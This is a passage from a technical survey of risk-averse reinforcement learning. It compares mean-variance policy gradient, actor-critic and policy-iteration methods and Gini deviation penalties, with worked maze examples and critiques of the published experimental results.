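Tamar and colleagues tested the method on a simple investment problem. All the money starts in a liquid asset with a fixed interest rate. At each step the agent either moves a fixed fraction of its cash into a non-liquid asset or does nothing. The non-liquid asset locks up the money for a set number of steps, pays an interest rate that switches randomly between high and low, and sometimes defaults. The state records how much money matures at each future step and whether the current rate is above or below average. The reward is the logarithm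 of the investment return, and these logarithms add up over steps.

Tamar et al. trained three policies and plotted the distribution of returns for each. The first was trained to maximise the mean return, the second to maximise the mean while keeping the variance below 20, and the third to maximise the Sharpe ratio $J/\sqrt V$. The first policy earned more than the second but was riskier, and the third almost never bought the non-liquid asset. The experiment shows that the variance limit has the intended effect on one task, but it doesn't compare the method with other algorithms.

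The extreme caution of the Sharpe policy puzzled Tamar and colleagues, who call for more research on it. The gradient of the ratio suggests an explanation, since it points in the direction

$$\nabla J-\frac{J}{2V}\,\nabla V .$$

The penalty weight on variance is $J/(2V)$, which rises as the variance falls. Each reduction in variance therefore strengthens the incentive to reduce it further, until almost no risk remains. In the maze, a policy that always takes the short path already has a weight of $12/313.6\approx0.038$, three times the level at which the long path becomes better.

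### Perturbing the policy

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2013), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, consider discounted tasks that never end, so the agent cannot wait for a complete return. An actor-critic method instead uses learned estimates of the return from each state; the estimator is the critic and the policy is the actor. But for the mean square of the return, the gradient formula includes the gradient of $J(s')$ at every state the agent might reach. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh avoid this formula by running one trajectory with policy parameters $\theta$ and another with $\theta+\delta\Delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number and each entry of $\Delta$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Critics estimate the mean and mean square of the return from the starting state under each policy, extending a method that Tamar and colleagues published in 2013. For each quantity, the difference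 between the two policies' estimates, divided by $\delta\Delta_i$, approximates the derivative with respect to the $i$-th parameter. Changes in the other parameters also affect the difference, but their signs are random relative to $\Delta_i$, so their effects average out. The method needs two trajectories however many parameters there are, which is no fewer than double sampling needs. Prashanth and Fu acknowledge that it ignores the environment's structure, and note that a smaller $\delta$ reduces the bias but increases the noise.

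The algorithm also learns $\lambda$, on a third and slowest time scale, raising it when the estimated variance exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh prove convergence to a local saddle point, where the policy cannot improve for the current $\lambda$ and the update leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. The two-path maze with a limit of 80 has no such stable point. An agent on the short path exceeds the limit, so $\lambda$ rises until the agent switches to the long path at about 0.0131. The variance is then zero, so $\lambda$ falls until the agent switches back at about 0.0124. Tamar's squared penalty avoids this cycle because its effective weight on the variance responds immediately to changes in the variance.

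Their experiment used traffic lights on a two-by-two grid of roads, which has about $10^{32}$ states even with only 20 vehicles per lane. The risk-averse algorithms produced less variable totals than the risk-neutral ones, and the average wait at junctions was not significantly longer. In an extended version, *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014) add that the long-run cost was higher, as expected. They also say they knew of no convergence rates for actor-critic algorithms with several time scales.

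### MVP and its target return

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, set out to provide a convergence rate and to remove the need for separate time scales. Their algorithm, MVP, starts from an identity about squares. For any numbers $z$ and $y$, $2zy-y^2=z^2-(z-y)^2$, which is largest when $y=z$. Hence

$$z^2=\max_y\,(2zy-y^2).$$

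For fixed $y$, the expression on the right is linear in $z$, so if $z$ is an expectation, one sample is enough for an unbiased estimate of that expression. An unbiased estimate of the left side, $z^2$, needs more than one sample.

To apply the identity, divide the objective by $\lambda$ and complete the square:

$$\frac{J-\lambda V}{\lambda}=\frac J\lambda+J^2-\mathbb{E}[G^2]=\Big(J+\frac1{2\lambda}\Big)^2-\mathbb{E}[G^2]-\frac1{4\lambda^2}.$$

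The last term is a constant. Replacing the square with its maximum over $y$ gives a problem in two variables, the policy and the number $y$:

$$\max_{\theta,\,y}\ f(\theta,y),\qquad f(\theta,y)=2y\Big(J+\frac1{2\lambda}\Big)-y^2-\mathbb{E}[G^2].$$

For a fixed policy the best $y$ is $J+\frac{1}{2\lambda}$, and putting that value back recovers the original objective up to constants. For a fixed $y$, the gradient with respect to the policy is $2y\,\nabla J-\nabla\mathbb{E}[G^2]=\mathbb{E}\big[(2yR-R^2)\,\omega\big]$, which no longer contains a product of expectations. The weight on each trajectory's score is

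$$2yR-R^2=y^2-(R-y)^2 .$$

Since $y^2$ is the same for every trajectory, it has no effect on average. The remaining term is the squared distance between the return and $y$, so the policy step makes returns near $y$ more likely and returns far from it less likely. In effect, $y$ is a target set $1/(2\lambda)$ above the current mean $J$, and it rises as the mean does. With $\lambda=0.1$, the target is $J+5$.

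In the two-path maze at $p=\tfrac12$, with a goal reward of 20, the mean is 11 and the target is 16. The long path's return of 10 has a squared distance of 36 from the target. The short path's returns of −2, 12 and 26 have squared distances of 324, 16 and 100, which average 172.8 when weighted by probability. The step therefore favours the long path. At $\lambda=0.005$ the target would be 111. The short path would then have the smaller average squared distance, 9,958 against 10,201, because its higher mean outweighs its spread. A small $\lambda$ makes the agent nearly risk-neutral because it sets the target far above every possible return.

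The target also explains why a large $\lambda$ can stop an agent from learning to reach the goal. If the agent nearly always fails, with a return of −100, the target at $\lambda=0.1$ is about −95. A rare success with a return of 10 is 105 away from the target, while a failure is only 5 away, so the update discourages the success. The update favours successes only when the target is above −45, halfway between the two returns.

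### The algorithm and its guarantee

MVP is a block-coordinate method, which means that it improves one group of variables while holding the others fixed. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for one trajectory and record its return $R$ and score $\omega$.
2. Move the target: $y\leftarrow y+\beta_y\,(2R+\tfrac1\lambda-2y)$.
3. Move the policy, using the new target: $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta_\theta\,(2yR-R^2)\,\omega$.

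The algorithm has two variants. One uses step sizes that shrink over time and returns the last policy, while the other uses constant step sizes and returns a policy picked at random from the $N$ it has produced. Proofs about non-convex problems often use random selection because it is easier to bound the average over all iterations than to bound the last one.

Liu and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound for the constant-step variant. If both step sizes are proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, the expected squared length of the gradient of $f$ at the selected policy is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt N$. Halving the bound takes four times as many trajectories. The proof assumes that $f$ is smooth and that its gradient and the noise in the estimates are bounded. Like Tamar's theorem, it concerns points where the gradient is zero, which need not be the best policies. Their experiments use shrinking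 steps, which the finite-sample bound does not cover. For shrinking steps they prove only that the gradient tends to zero.

### One update rule, two arguments

Liu and colleagues describe Tamar's method as maximising $J-\lambda V$ for a fixed $\lambda$, without the squared excess. In that form its policy step is $\beta\,\big[R-\lambda(R^2-2\hat JR)\big]\omega$. Now write MVP's target as $y=\hat J+\frac1{2\lambda}$. The update of $y$ becomes

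$$\hat J\leftarrow\hat J+2\beta_y\,(R-\hat J),$$

which is Tamar's running mean with $\alpha=2\beta_y$. The policy step becomes

$$\beta_\theta\,(2yR-R^2)\,\omega=\frac{\beta_\theta}{\lambda}\Big[R-\lambda\big(R^2-2\hat JR\big)\Big]\omega,$$

which is Tamar's policy step with $\beta=\beta_\theta/\lambda$. The only remaining difference is that MVP updates the running mean before the policy step, while Tamar's method uses the old value.

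MVP therefore mainly contributes a better argument for an existing update. In Tamar's analysis, a step taken with an outdated $\hat J$ follows a wrong gradient, so the lag has to vanish, and the theorem requires the ratio of the step sizes to go to zero. In the analysis of MVP, the same step follows the correct gradient of $f$ for the current $y$. An outdated target slows progress, but both steps still climb the same function. The step sizes can therefore stay in proportion, and the convergence proof for shrinking steps assumes that their ratio stays between fixed positive bounds.

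Updating the target first has a cost, however. The new $y$ gives weight $a=2\beta_y$ to the newest return, which then multiplies itself in the policy step. Substituting the update of $y$ into the weight gives

$$2\Big[(1-a)\,y+\frac{a}{2\lambda}\Big]R-(1-2a)\,R^2 ,$$

where $y$ is now the old target. The penalty on $R^2$ has shrunk. At $\beta_y=\tfrac14$ it is gone, and at $\beta_y=\tfrac12$ the weight is $R^2+R/\lambda$, which rewards spread. In the maze at $\lambda=0.1$, a weight of $a=0.1$ changes the average step from −34.2 to −25.3. Liu and colleagues say that they update $y$ first to obtain unbiased estimates, but their own analysis allows for a bias proportional to the step size, and this is its source. Using the old $y$ removes it. A user of MVP therefore need not make the policy much slower than the target, but should keep $\beta_y$ well below ¼.

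### How MVP performed

Liu and colleagues compared MVP on three tasks with the risk-neutral policy gradient, Tamar's method, and two variants of MVP. One variant, SGA, updates both variables at once from their old values. The other, RCPG, updates only one, chosen by a coin toss. They chose $\lambda$ for each algorithm by grid search.

The first task is Tamar's portfolio problem over 50 steps. The liquid asset multiplies money by 1.001 and the non-liquid one by 1.1 or 2. The non-liquid asset matures after four steps and has a 5 per cent chance of default. The agent can invest a fifth of its cash at a time. In the second task, the agent holds an option to sell an asset at 1 or buy it at 1.5, and decides when to exercise it. The price starts at 1.25 and changes for up to 20 steps. At each step it is multiplied by 9/8 with probability 0.45 and by 8/9 otherwise. In the third task, a buyer either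 accepts the current price or waits. If the buyer waits, the price doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves. The table gives the means that Liu and colleagues report, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Algorithm | Portfolio | Stopping | Option |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVP | 29.754 (0.325) | −1.4767 (0.00456) | 0.2478 (0.00482) |
| Plain policy gradient | 29.170 (1.177) | −1.4769 (0.00754) | 0.2477 (0.00922) |
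| Tamar's method | 28.575 (0.857) | −2.8553 (0.00415) | 0.2240 (0.00694) |
| SGA | 29.679 (0.658) | −1.4805 (0.00583) | 0.2470 (0.00679) |
| RCPG | 29.340 (0.789) | −1.4872 (0.00721) | 0.2447 (0.00819) |

MVP has the highest mean in every column and the lowest standard deviation in two of them. Compared with the plain policy gradient, it cuts the standard deviation by 72 per cent on the portfolio task and by 40 to 50 per cent on the others. In the stopping task, Tamar's method has a slightly lower standard deviation than MVP, but its agent pays almost twice as much.

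These results are weaker evidence for MVP than they look. SGA has the same update as Tamar's method with a linear penalty, apart from the names of the step sizes. If Liu and colleagues ran Tamar's method in the form they describe, the large gap between it and SGA must come from the step sizes, the chosen $\lambda$ or chance. The gap supports their complaint that two-time-scale schedules are hard to tune, but it does not show that MVP's formula is better. In the portfolio column, MVP also has a higher mean than the risk-neutral policy gradient, which tries to maximise only the mean, so the risk-neutral method had evidently not reached its optimum.

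The standard deviations in the option column are also too small to describe single payoffs. Exercising the option can pay only certain amounts, because the price moves between fixed levels, and the payoffs nearest to the mean of 0.248 are 0.220 and 0.280. A single payoff with that mean must have a standard deviation of at least 0.030, more than three times the largest figure in the column. The reported numbers are probably standard deviations of averages over many episodes. If every method averaged the same number of episodes, the ratios between methods still hold, but the absolute values are a poor measure of the risk of one run.

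The stopping task hardly tests the trade-off between mean and variance. A buyer who accepts the first price always pays 1.25, which is less than the average cost under any method in the table and has no variance, so every method could have reduced risk without raising the average cost.

### Noise and large returns

Both methods update the policy from one trajectory at a time, and neither original algorithm subtracts a baseline. Tamar and colleagues mention the idea only as future work. The omission matters because the $y^2$ in MVP's weight adds noise, just as $J^2$ does in the usual variance gradient. In the maze at $p=\tfrac12$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the true gradient of $f$ with respect to the policy is −34.2 whether the goal pays 20 or 40. The standard deviation of a single-trajectory estimate, with $y$ at its best value, is as follows:

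| Weight on the score | Goal pays 20 | Goal pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| $2yR-R^2$, as in MVP | 88 | 598 |
| $-(R-y)^2$ | 69 | 69 |
| $c-(R-y)^2$, with $c$ the average squared distance | 45 | 45 |

Reducing the noise to the size of the gradient takes about 7 trajectories when the goal reward is 20 and about 300 when it is 40. The finite-sample bound also worsens, because it contains the variance of this noise, which is 46 times larger at a goal reward of 40. Dropping $y^2$ removes the dependence on the goal reward, and subtracting a running average of the squared distance reduces the noise further with one more line of code. Tamar's method with a linear penalty has the same noise relative to its gradient, and the same change reduces it.

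Large returns also make the step size hard to choose. For the long path, MVP's weight is 220 when the goal's reward is 20 and 1,260 when it is 40, so a step size that suits the first maze moves the policy nearly six times as far in the second. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the agent more cautious, as with any variance penalty. The target stays 5 points above the mean, but those 5 points are now equal to only half a point in the old units.

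Tamar's squared penalty has an extra weakness because it also depends on $\hat V$, and the running estimate uses $R^2-\hat J^2$. Suppose the goal reward is 40, $\alpha=0.05$, and $\hat V$ is correct at 79.4. A return of 46 would raise the estimate to 133, while a return of 18 would lower it to 44. With a variance limit of 80, the first return would produce a heavy penalty and the second would produce none, although the policy has hardly changed. Averaging $(R-\hat J)^2$ instead would give estimates of 87 and 84.

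A baseline that depends on the state, like the one in REINFORCE, takes more work. In risk-neutral learning, the rewards collected before an action drop out of that action's update. Here they do not, because the same future reward can bring the total closer to the target or carry it further past, depending on what the agent has already collected. If the agent has collected $c_t$ by the time it reaches state $s$, the expected squared distance without discounting is

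$$\big(c_t+J(s)-y\big)^2+V(s).$$

This is a valid baseline because it does not depend on the next action. But it requires learned estimates of the mean and variance from every state, and a record of the reward so far.

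## Penalising variation at each step

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, proposed penalising how far each reward lies from the policy's average reward. A penalty on single rewards needs no record of the reward collected so far, unlike a penalty on the variance of the whole return.

### Per-step reward variance

Suppose an observer runs the policy and picks time step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. The state and action at that step follow the discounted state-action distribution

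$$d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

An episode that has ended counts as continuing with rewards of zero. The average reward under this distribution is $\mu=\mathbb{E}_d[r]=(1-\gamma)J$, and the per-step reward variance is

$$V_{\text{step}}=\mathbb{E}_d\big[(r-\mu)^2\big].$$

If rewards are random, $r$ must be the sampled reward, not its average, because averaging would hide the noise in the reward from the maze's red cell. The new objective is $\mu-\lambda V_{\text{step}}$.

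Per-step variance limits the variance of the return. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, and the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares, so

$$(1-\gamma)^2(G-J)^2=\Big(\sum_t(1-\gamma)\gamma^t(r_t-\mu)\Big)^2\le\sum_t(1-\gamma)\gamma^t(r_t-\mu)^2 .$$

Taking expectations gives the bound of Bisi and colleagues:

$$V\le\frac{V_{\text{step}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

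The bound can be very loose when $\gamma$ is near 1. In two example environments, every reward is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first draws a new sign at each step, while the second draws one sign at the start and keeps it. Both have $V_{\text{step}}=1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 10,000 for both, but the return variance is about 50 in the first and 10,000 in the second. For independent rewards, the bound is too high by a factor of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 199 here and 1,999 at $\gamma=0.999$. A per-step penalty treats the two environments as equally risky because it ignores correlation between rewards.

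For the short path through the maze, with a goal reward of 20 and $\gamma=0.999$, the bound is about 560,000, while the true variance is below 157. Guaranteeing a given value of $J-\lambda V$ through the bound would require a weight of $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ on $V_{\text{step}}$, which would raise the threshold from 0.0128 to 12.8. At that weight, the best policy never goes near the goal. Per-step variance is therefore useful as a substitute for the variance of returns, with its own $\lambda$, but the bound offers little practical guarantee.

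### TRVO

The new objective is the average of a changed reward:

$$\mu-\lambda V_{\text{step}}=\mathbb{E}_d\big[r-\lambda(r-\mu)^2\big].$$

This has the form of a risk-neutral problem, except that $\mu$ depends on the policy, so the modified reward for the same action in the same state changes as the agent learns.

The gradient is not affected by this shift. A small change in $\theta$ alters the changed reward by $2\lambda(r-\mu)$ times the change in $\mu$, which averages to zero because $r-\mu$ does. The agent can thus hold $\mu$ fixed during an update. The expected sum of future squared deviations then satisfies

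$$X(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mu)^2+\gamma X(s',a')\big],$$

which is as simple as the equation for the mean return. It contains no means of continuations, the terms that made the Bellman equation for $V$ awkward.

Holding $\mu$ fixed is also safe for larger changes of policy. The average squared distance from any fixed number equals the variance plus the squared distance of that number from the mean. If a new policy has average reward $\mu'$ and distribution $d'$, its objective is therefore

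$$\mathbb{E}_{d'}\big[r-\lambda(r-\mu)^2\big]+\lambda(\mu'-\mu)^2 .$$

The last term is never negative, so a policy that does better under the old changed reward improves the true objective by at least as much.

The remaining difficulty is that the data come from states the old policy visited. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a risk-neutral method from 2015, addresses this by limiting how far the action probabilities can move in one update. TRVO applies the same limit with the changed reward. In theory no update makes the objective worse, but the approximations in the practical algorithm remove this guarantee.

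Luo and colleagues say the trust region was necessary because the reward depends on the policy. Bisi and colleagues instead argue that an agent that learns while trading or controlling a robot must avoid harmful updates. They also present VOLA-PG, a policy gradient method for the same objective with no trust region. An unbiased estimate of $X$ needs three independent sets of trajectories. VOLA-PG uses only one, which introduces a bias that vanishes as the batch grows.

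Bisi and colleagues tested VOLA-PG on a version of Tamar's portfolio problem in which the reward is the change in liquid assets. Although VOLA-PG penalises per-step variance instead of return variance, it achieved almost the same combinations of mean return and return variance as Tamar's method, with lower per-step variance. In a second task, which used daily S&P 500 prices from the 1980s to 2019, transaction costs and 50-day episodes, TRVO achieved better trade-offs than TRPO with an exponential utility applied to each reward. The results don't show how the policies would perform on new market data, which they leave to future work.

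### MVPI

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, made the changed reward independent of the current policy. Expanding the variance gives $\mathbb{E}_d[r-\lambda r^2]+\lambda\mu^2$. The identity used in MVP then replaces $\mu^2$ with the maximum of $2\mu y-y^2$ over $y$, so the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ f(\pi,y),\qquad f(\pi,y)=\mathbb{E}_d[\hat r]-\lambda y^2,\qquad \hat r=r-\lambda r^2+2\lambda ry .$$

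Mean-variance policy iteration (MVPI) alternates between two steps:

1. Measure the current policy's average reward and set $y=(1-\gamma)J$.
2. Keep $y$ fixed and find the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of $\hat r$.

In the second step, $\hat r$ depends only on the observed reward and the known number $y$, so the task is an ordinary MDP that any risk-neutral learner can solve. The learner can reuse experience from earlier policies by recomputing $\hat r$ for each stored reward whenever $y$ changes. It can also use a deterministic policy.

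If the second step finds the best policy for the current $y$, the objective never falls. For the old policy $\pi$, the new policy $\pi'$ and $y$ set to the old average reward,

$$\max_z f(\pi',z)\ \ge\ f(\pi',y)\ \ge\ f(\pi,y)=\max_z f(\pi,z),$$

and the two outer expressions are the true objectives of the two policies. With $y=\mu$, moreover, $\hat r-\lambda y^2=r-\lambda(r-\mu)^2$, which is TRVO's changed reward. Zhang and colleagues accordingly describe TRVO as MVPI with TRPO as the learner.

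Steady improvement does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, another always gives 1, and $\lambda=2$. Neither reward varies, so the second action is better. But an agent that starts with the first action sets $y=0$, which turns a reward of 1 into $1-2=-1$, and it never switches. As a function of the original reward $r$, the changed reward is a parabola that peaks at a target of $r=y+1/(2\lambda)$. MVP sets a similar target for the whole return, while MVPI sets one for each reward and so discourages rewards far above the target as well as far below it.

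### Results on simulated robots

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined MVPI with TD3, a risk-neutral algorithm for continuous actions that reuses stored experience and learns a deterministic policy. They set $y$ to the average of the last 10,000 rewards. They used eight tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every action. Each algorithm trained for a million steps in each of ten runs, followed by 100 test episodes.

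The table gives their results for $\lambda=1$ as changes relative to risk-neutral TD3. The variances are of the whole return, although both algorithms penalise per-step variance.

| Task | MVPI-TD3: mean | MVPI-TD3: variance | MVPI-TD3: Sharpe ratio | TRVO: mean | TRVO: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0% | 0% | 0% | −1% | +30,000,000% |
| Double pendulum | +1% | −41% | +32% | −17% | +365% |
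| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% | +285% | −87% | −92% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% | +30% | −61% | 0% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | +42% | −7% | +18% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | +81% | −25% | −57% |
| Reacher | −1% | 0% | −1% | −12% | +102% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% | +130% | −85% | −97% |

MVPI-TD3 reduced the variance in six tasks, in three of them with almost no reduction in the mean. Zhang and colleagues score the algorithms by the mean return minus the variance, and on that score MVPI-TD3 beat TD3 in six tasks and TRVO in seven. But the score is a poor guide because the variance dominates it in several tasks. In HalfCheetah, a robot with a return of zero in every episode would improve on TD3's score by 100 per cent, slightly more than MVPI-TD3's 99 per cent. The Sharpe ratio is better evidence here because it does not depend on $\lambda$, and it also rose in six tasks.

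The comparison with TRVO mostly reflects the choice of learner. Zhang and colleagues ran TRVO as MVPI with PPO, and they attribute its lower scores to PPO performing worse than TD3.

They also tested Tamar's method, MVP and the perturbation method of Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh. Apart from MVP on Reacher, these learned almost nothing, even after extensive tuning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the noise from multiplying a squared return by a score, and say that expanding the square to apply baselines would take too much computation. That may be true for baselines that depend on the state, but subtracting a constant takes little computation and removes much of the noise. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against the original algorithms than against penalising the variance of the return.

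### The objection from the maze

If the policy, the environment and the rewards are all deterministic, the return has no variance, but the per-step variance is still positive unless every reward is the same. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with the long path through the maze. Without discounting, the per-step variance over the path's eleven rewards is 10 when the goal reward is 10 and about 36.4 when it is 20. Raising the goal reward therefore more than triples the penalty without adding any risk.

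They then work through what MVPI does with $\lambda=0.2$. An untrained agent typically uses up its 100 moves, for a discounted return of about −95.2, so $y=0.001\times(-95.2)=-0.0952$. The goal reward of 20 becomes

$$20-0.2\times 20^2+2(0.2)(20)(-0.0952)\approx 20-80-0.76=-60.76 ,$$

and a goal reward of 40 becomes about −281.5. The parabola peaks at 2.4, so the agent values a reward of 20 the same as a loss of about 15. Luo and colleagues also blame the negative $y$ of an untrained agent, but here that term contributes less than 1 point.

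The red cell's possible rewards of −15, −1 and 13 become about −59.4, −1.2 and −21.3, with an average of −32.5. An ordinary move changes from −1 to about −1.16. (Luo and colleagues leave ordinary moves at −1, which alters the totals slightly but not the ranking.) The discounted totals are:

| Behaviour | Goal pays 20 | Goal pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | −72 | −290 |
| Short path | −101 | −320 |
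| Never reaching the goal | −111 | −111 |

With a goal reward of 20, the long path is still best, but only because wandering for 100 moves is worse than collecting the changed goal reward. MVPI found this path in the experiments. It failed with a goal reward of 40, and a better learner would not help, because avoiding the goal then maximises $\mu-\lambda V_{\text{step}}$. TRVO has the same objective and therefore the same problem.

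By the same calculation, though, the long path is best with a goal reward of 40 if $\lambda$ is smaller, between about 0.013 and 0.08. Luo and colleagues tried only 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so their experiment does not show that MVPI must fail in this maze. But the upper limit falls as the goal reward rises, from about 0.32 at a reward of 20 to about 0.08 at 40, and above a reward of roughly 140 no value of $\lambda$ leads the agent to the long path. A penalty on the variance of the return avoids this problem, because the $\lambda$ at which the two paths tie does not depend on the goal reward.

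### When short-term variation matters

Some users do care about variation within a run. Bisi and colleagues give the example of a bank that monitors its trading positions every day. Return variance suits an investment judged once a year, but it doesn't reflect a large loss in March that a gain in April cancels. They also describe a deterministic problem with two policies. One repeatedly loses 1 and recovers it, while the other repeatedly loses 10 and recovers it, with a slightly higher average. Neither return has any variance, so the policy with larger swings always scores higher under a mean-variance objective, whereas the policy with smaller swings can score higher under the per-step objective.

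This reply shifts the aim from a predictable total to smooth rewards. Per-step variance is the right quantity for someone who wants smooth rewards, and the goal reward in the maze does make the rewards uneven, but per-step variance is only a substitute for someone who wants a predictable total.

The substitute works best when the noise is limited to particular places and the other rewards are of similar size. Each visit to the red cell adds 157.8 to the sum of squared rewards, while an ordinary cell adds 1, so the penalty directly discourages entering the red cell. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. In their robot tasks, MVPI learned to avoid noisy regions, but it failed when the noise faded gradually with distance travelled.

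### Actor-critics with a variance penalty

Another approach keeps the variance of the return as the penalty but learns it one step at a time. Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, use two critics. The first estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its temporal-difference error is the gap between that estimate and what the next step suggests:

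$$\delta=r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

The second critic estimates the variance of the return from the same point,

$$\sigma(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2+\gamma^2\sigma(s',a')\big].$$

The algorithm, VPAC, then updates the policy along each action's score, multiplied by $\gamma^tQ(s,a)-\lambda\gamma^{2t}\sigma(s,a)$. The penalty therefore affects the policy update but not the estimate of the mean return.

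Jain and colleagues present this as the gradient of their variance-penalised objective, but it omits a term. The missing term accounts for how a later choice changes the mean of the remaining return, which can offset or add to earlier luck. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's two-step example, no variance remains after the second choice, so VPAC moves towards taking the extra 1 whatever the first reward was. But if the agent always takes the 1 after a first reward of 0, and takes it half the time after a first reward of 1, the true gradient for $\lambda>2$ points towards refusing it after a first reward of 1. The omission does less harm when the noise comes after the choice that exposes the agent to it, as in the maze.

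Their first test was a grid of four rooms with a patch of cells whose rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 8. VPAC learned to go round the patch. On three MuJoCo tasks, they added the variance critic to PPO, with these results:

| Task | PPO: mean | VPAC: mean | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,557 | 1,373 | 93% |
| Hopper | 1,944 | 1,624 | 39% |
| Walker2d | 3,058 | 2,625 | 24% |

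VPAC reduced the mean return by 12 to 16 per cent. An older method that estimates the mean square of the return kept the mean close to PPO's. It halved the variance in HalfCheetah but changed it little in the other two tasks.

In the off-policy version, one policy collects the data while the agent learns another. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the next action's probability under the learned policy to that under the data-collecting policy. The algorithm multiplies $Q(s',a')$ by $\rho$ and $\sigma(s',a')$ by $\rho^2$. The second critic therefore estimates the variance of the reweighted return, which includes noise from the weights. If the data-collecting policy chooses among four actions with equal probability and the learned policy is deterministic, $\rho$ is 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so the penalty can be positive even in an environment with no randomness. In grid and continuous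 worlds with a noisy puddle, the method still learned to avoid the puddle and had lower variance than the methods it was compared with.

Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, put the penalty inside the Bellman update and drop the second critic. Their version of Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action directly, moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

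$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')-\lambda\hat\sigma(s',a')\big].$$

The penalties therefore accumulate along the path. $\hat\sigma$ measures how much the estimates of $Q$ vary. One version, random scaling, measures how the running average of the estimates has moved during training. The other keeps ten copies of the table of estimates, updates each on a random half of the observed transitions, and takes the variance between copies. Both cap $\hat\sigma$ at a fixed limit.

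Panda and colleagues' convergence proof requires $\hat\sigma$ to be bounded but not accurate. This makes the theorem's conditions easier to meet but its result less informative, since it does not guarantee that the learned policy has a low return variance. The return variance can differ greatly from $\hat\sigma$. If the step sizes shrink as the theorem requires and the agent keeps trying every action, the ten copies approach the same values and their disagreement disappears, however noisy the rewards are.

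In a 12-by-12 puddle world, random scaling with $\lambda=0.1$ cut the variance of the return from about 3,000 to about 500 while keeping a similar mean. With continuous states, both versions reduced the variance by 40 to 50 per cent relative to a risk-neutral actor-critic, about as much as VPAC did.

Panda and colleagues also simulated a production line for superconducting wire, using a model fitted to 58,240 plant measurements. The aim is a high and steady critical current, the largest current the wire can carry without resistance. With $\lambda=0.01$, random scaling reduced the standard deviation of that current late in each run from 55.4 to 14.1 amperes, and the standard deviation of the return from 6.78 to 2.52. The mean current fell by 6.3 per cent. At $\lambda=1$, the standard deviation of the return was higher, at 4.16. Panda and colleagues did not use these policies to make real wire,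 and they wrote the noise model themselves. It adds noise near the limits of the controls and after sudden adjustments, so a policy could reduce its risk by avoiding particular states and actions.

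## What Gini deviation measures

A variance penalty grows with the square of the rewards because variance squares the difference between two returns. Gini deviation uses the absolute difference instead. For two independent returns $R_1$ and $R_2$ of the same policy,

$$D=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|R_1-R_2|,\qquad V=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R_1-R_2)^2\big].$$

In the maze, two independent visits to the red cell pay the same with probability 0.36, differ by 14 with probability 0.32 and differ by 28 with probability 0.32. So

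$$D=\tfrac12\,(0.32\times14+0.32\times28)=6.72 .$$

The long path therefore becomes better once $\lambda$ exceeds $d/6.72$, where $d$ is again how much the detour lowers the mean return. For $d=2$ the threshold is 0.298. With rewards ten times as large, the threshold is $20/67.2$, which is the same number. Unlike the variance penalty, the Gini deviation penalty can therefore keep the same $\lambda$ when the rewards are rescaled.

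Corrado Gini introduced the measure in 1912. According to Luo and colleagues' 2025 comparison, he thought a measure of variability should not depend on the centre of a distribution, as variance does by measuring distances from the mean. Dividing $D$ by the mean gives the Gini coefficient, an index of income inequality. Shlomo Yitzhaki brought the measure into portfolio choice in 1982. That year, in *Mean-Gini, Portfolio Theory, and the Pricing of Risky Assets*, Shalit and Yitzhaki presented it as a replacement for variance that is just as simple but also respects stochastic dominance, a way of ranking gambles that almost everyone would accept. The early work was mostly theoretical. Bey and Howe (1984) pointed out that Yitzhaki had not examined how the criterion behaves on real data. In 1999 it still seemed to get little attention in applied studies, according to Ogryczak's *Stochastic Dominance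 Relation and Linear Programming Mean–Risk Models*.

Some authors leave out the factor of one half, which doubles the measure and halves every value of $\lambda$ that goes with it.

### Weights that depend on rank

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the return is at most $x$, and let $F^{-1}(a)$ be the $a$-quantile. A computer can simulate a return by drawing $a$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and looking up $F^{-1}(a)$. For two returns it draws two values of $a$, and the larger of these has probability density $2a$. The better of two independent returns therefore averages $\int_0^1F^{-1}(a)\,2a\,da$. It also averages $J+D$, because the better return lies above the midpoint of the pair by half their difference. Subtracting $J$ gives the quantile form:

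$$D=\int_0^1F^{-1}(a)\,(2a-1)\,da .$$

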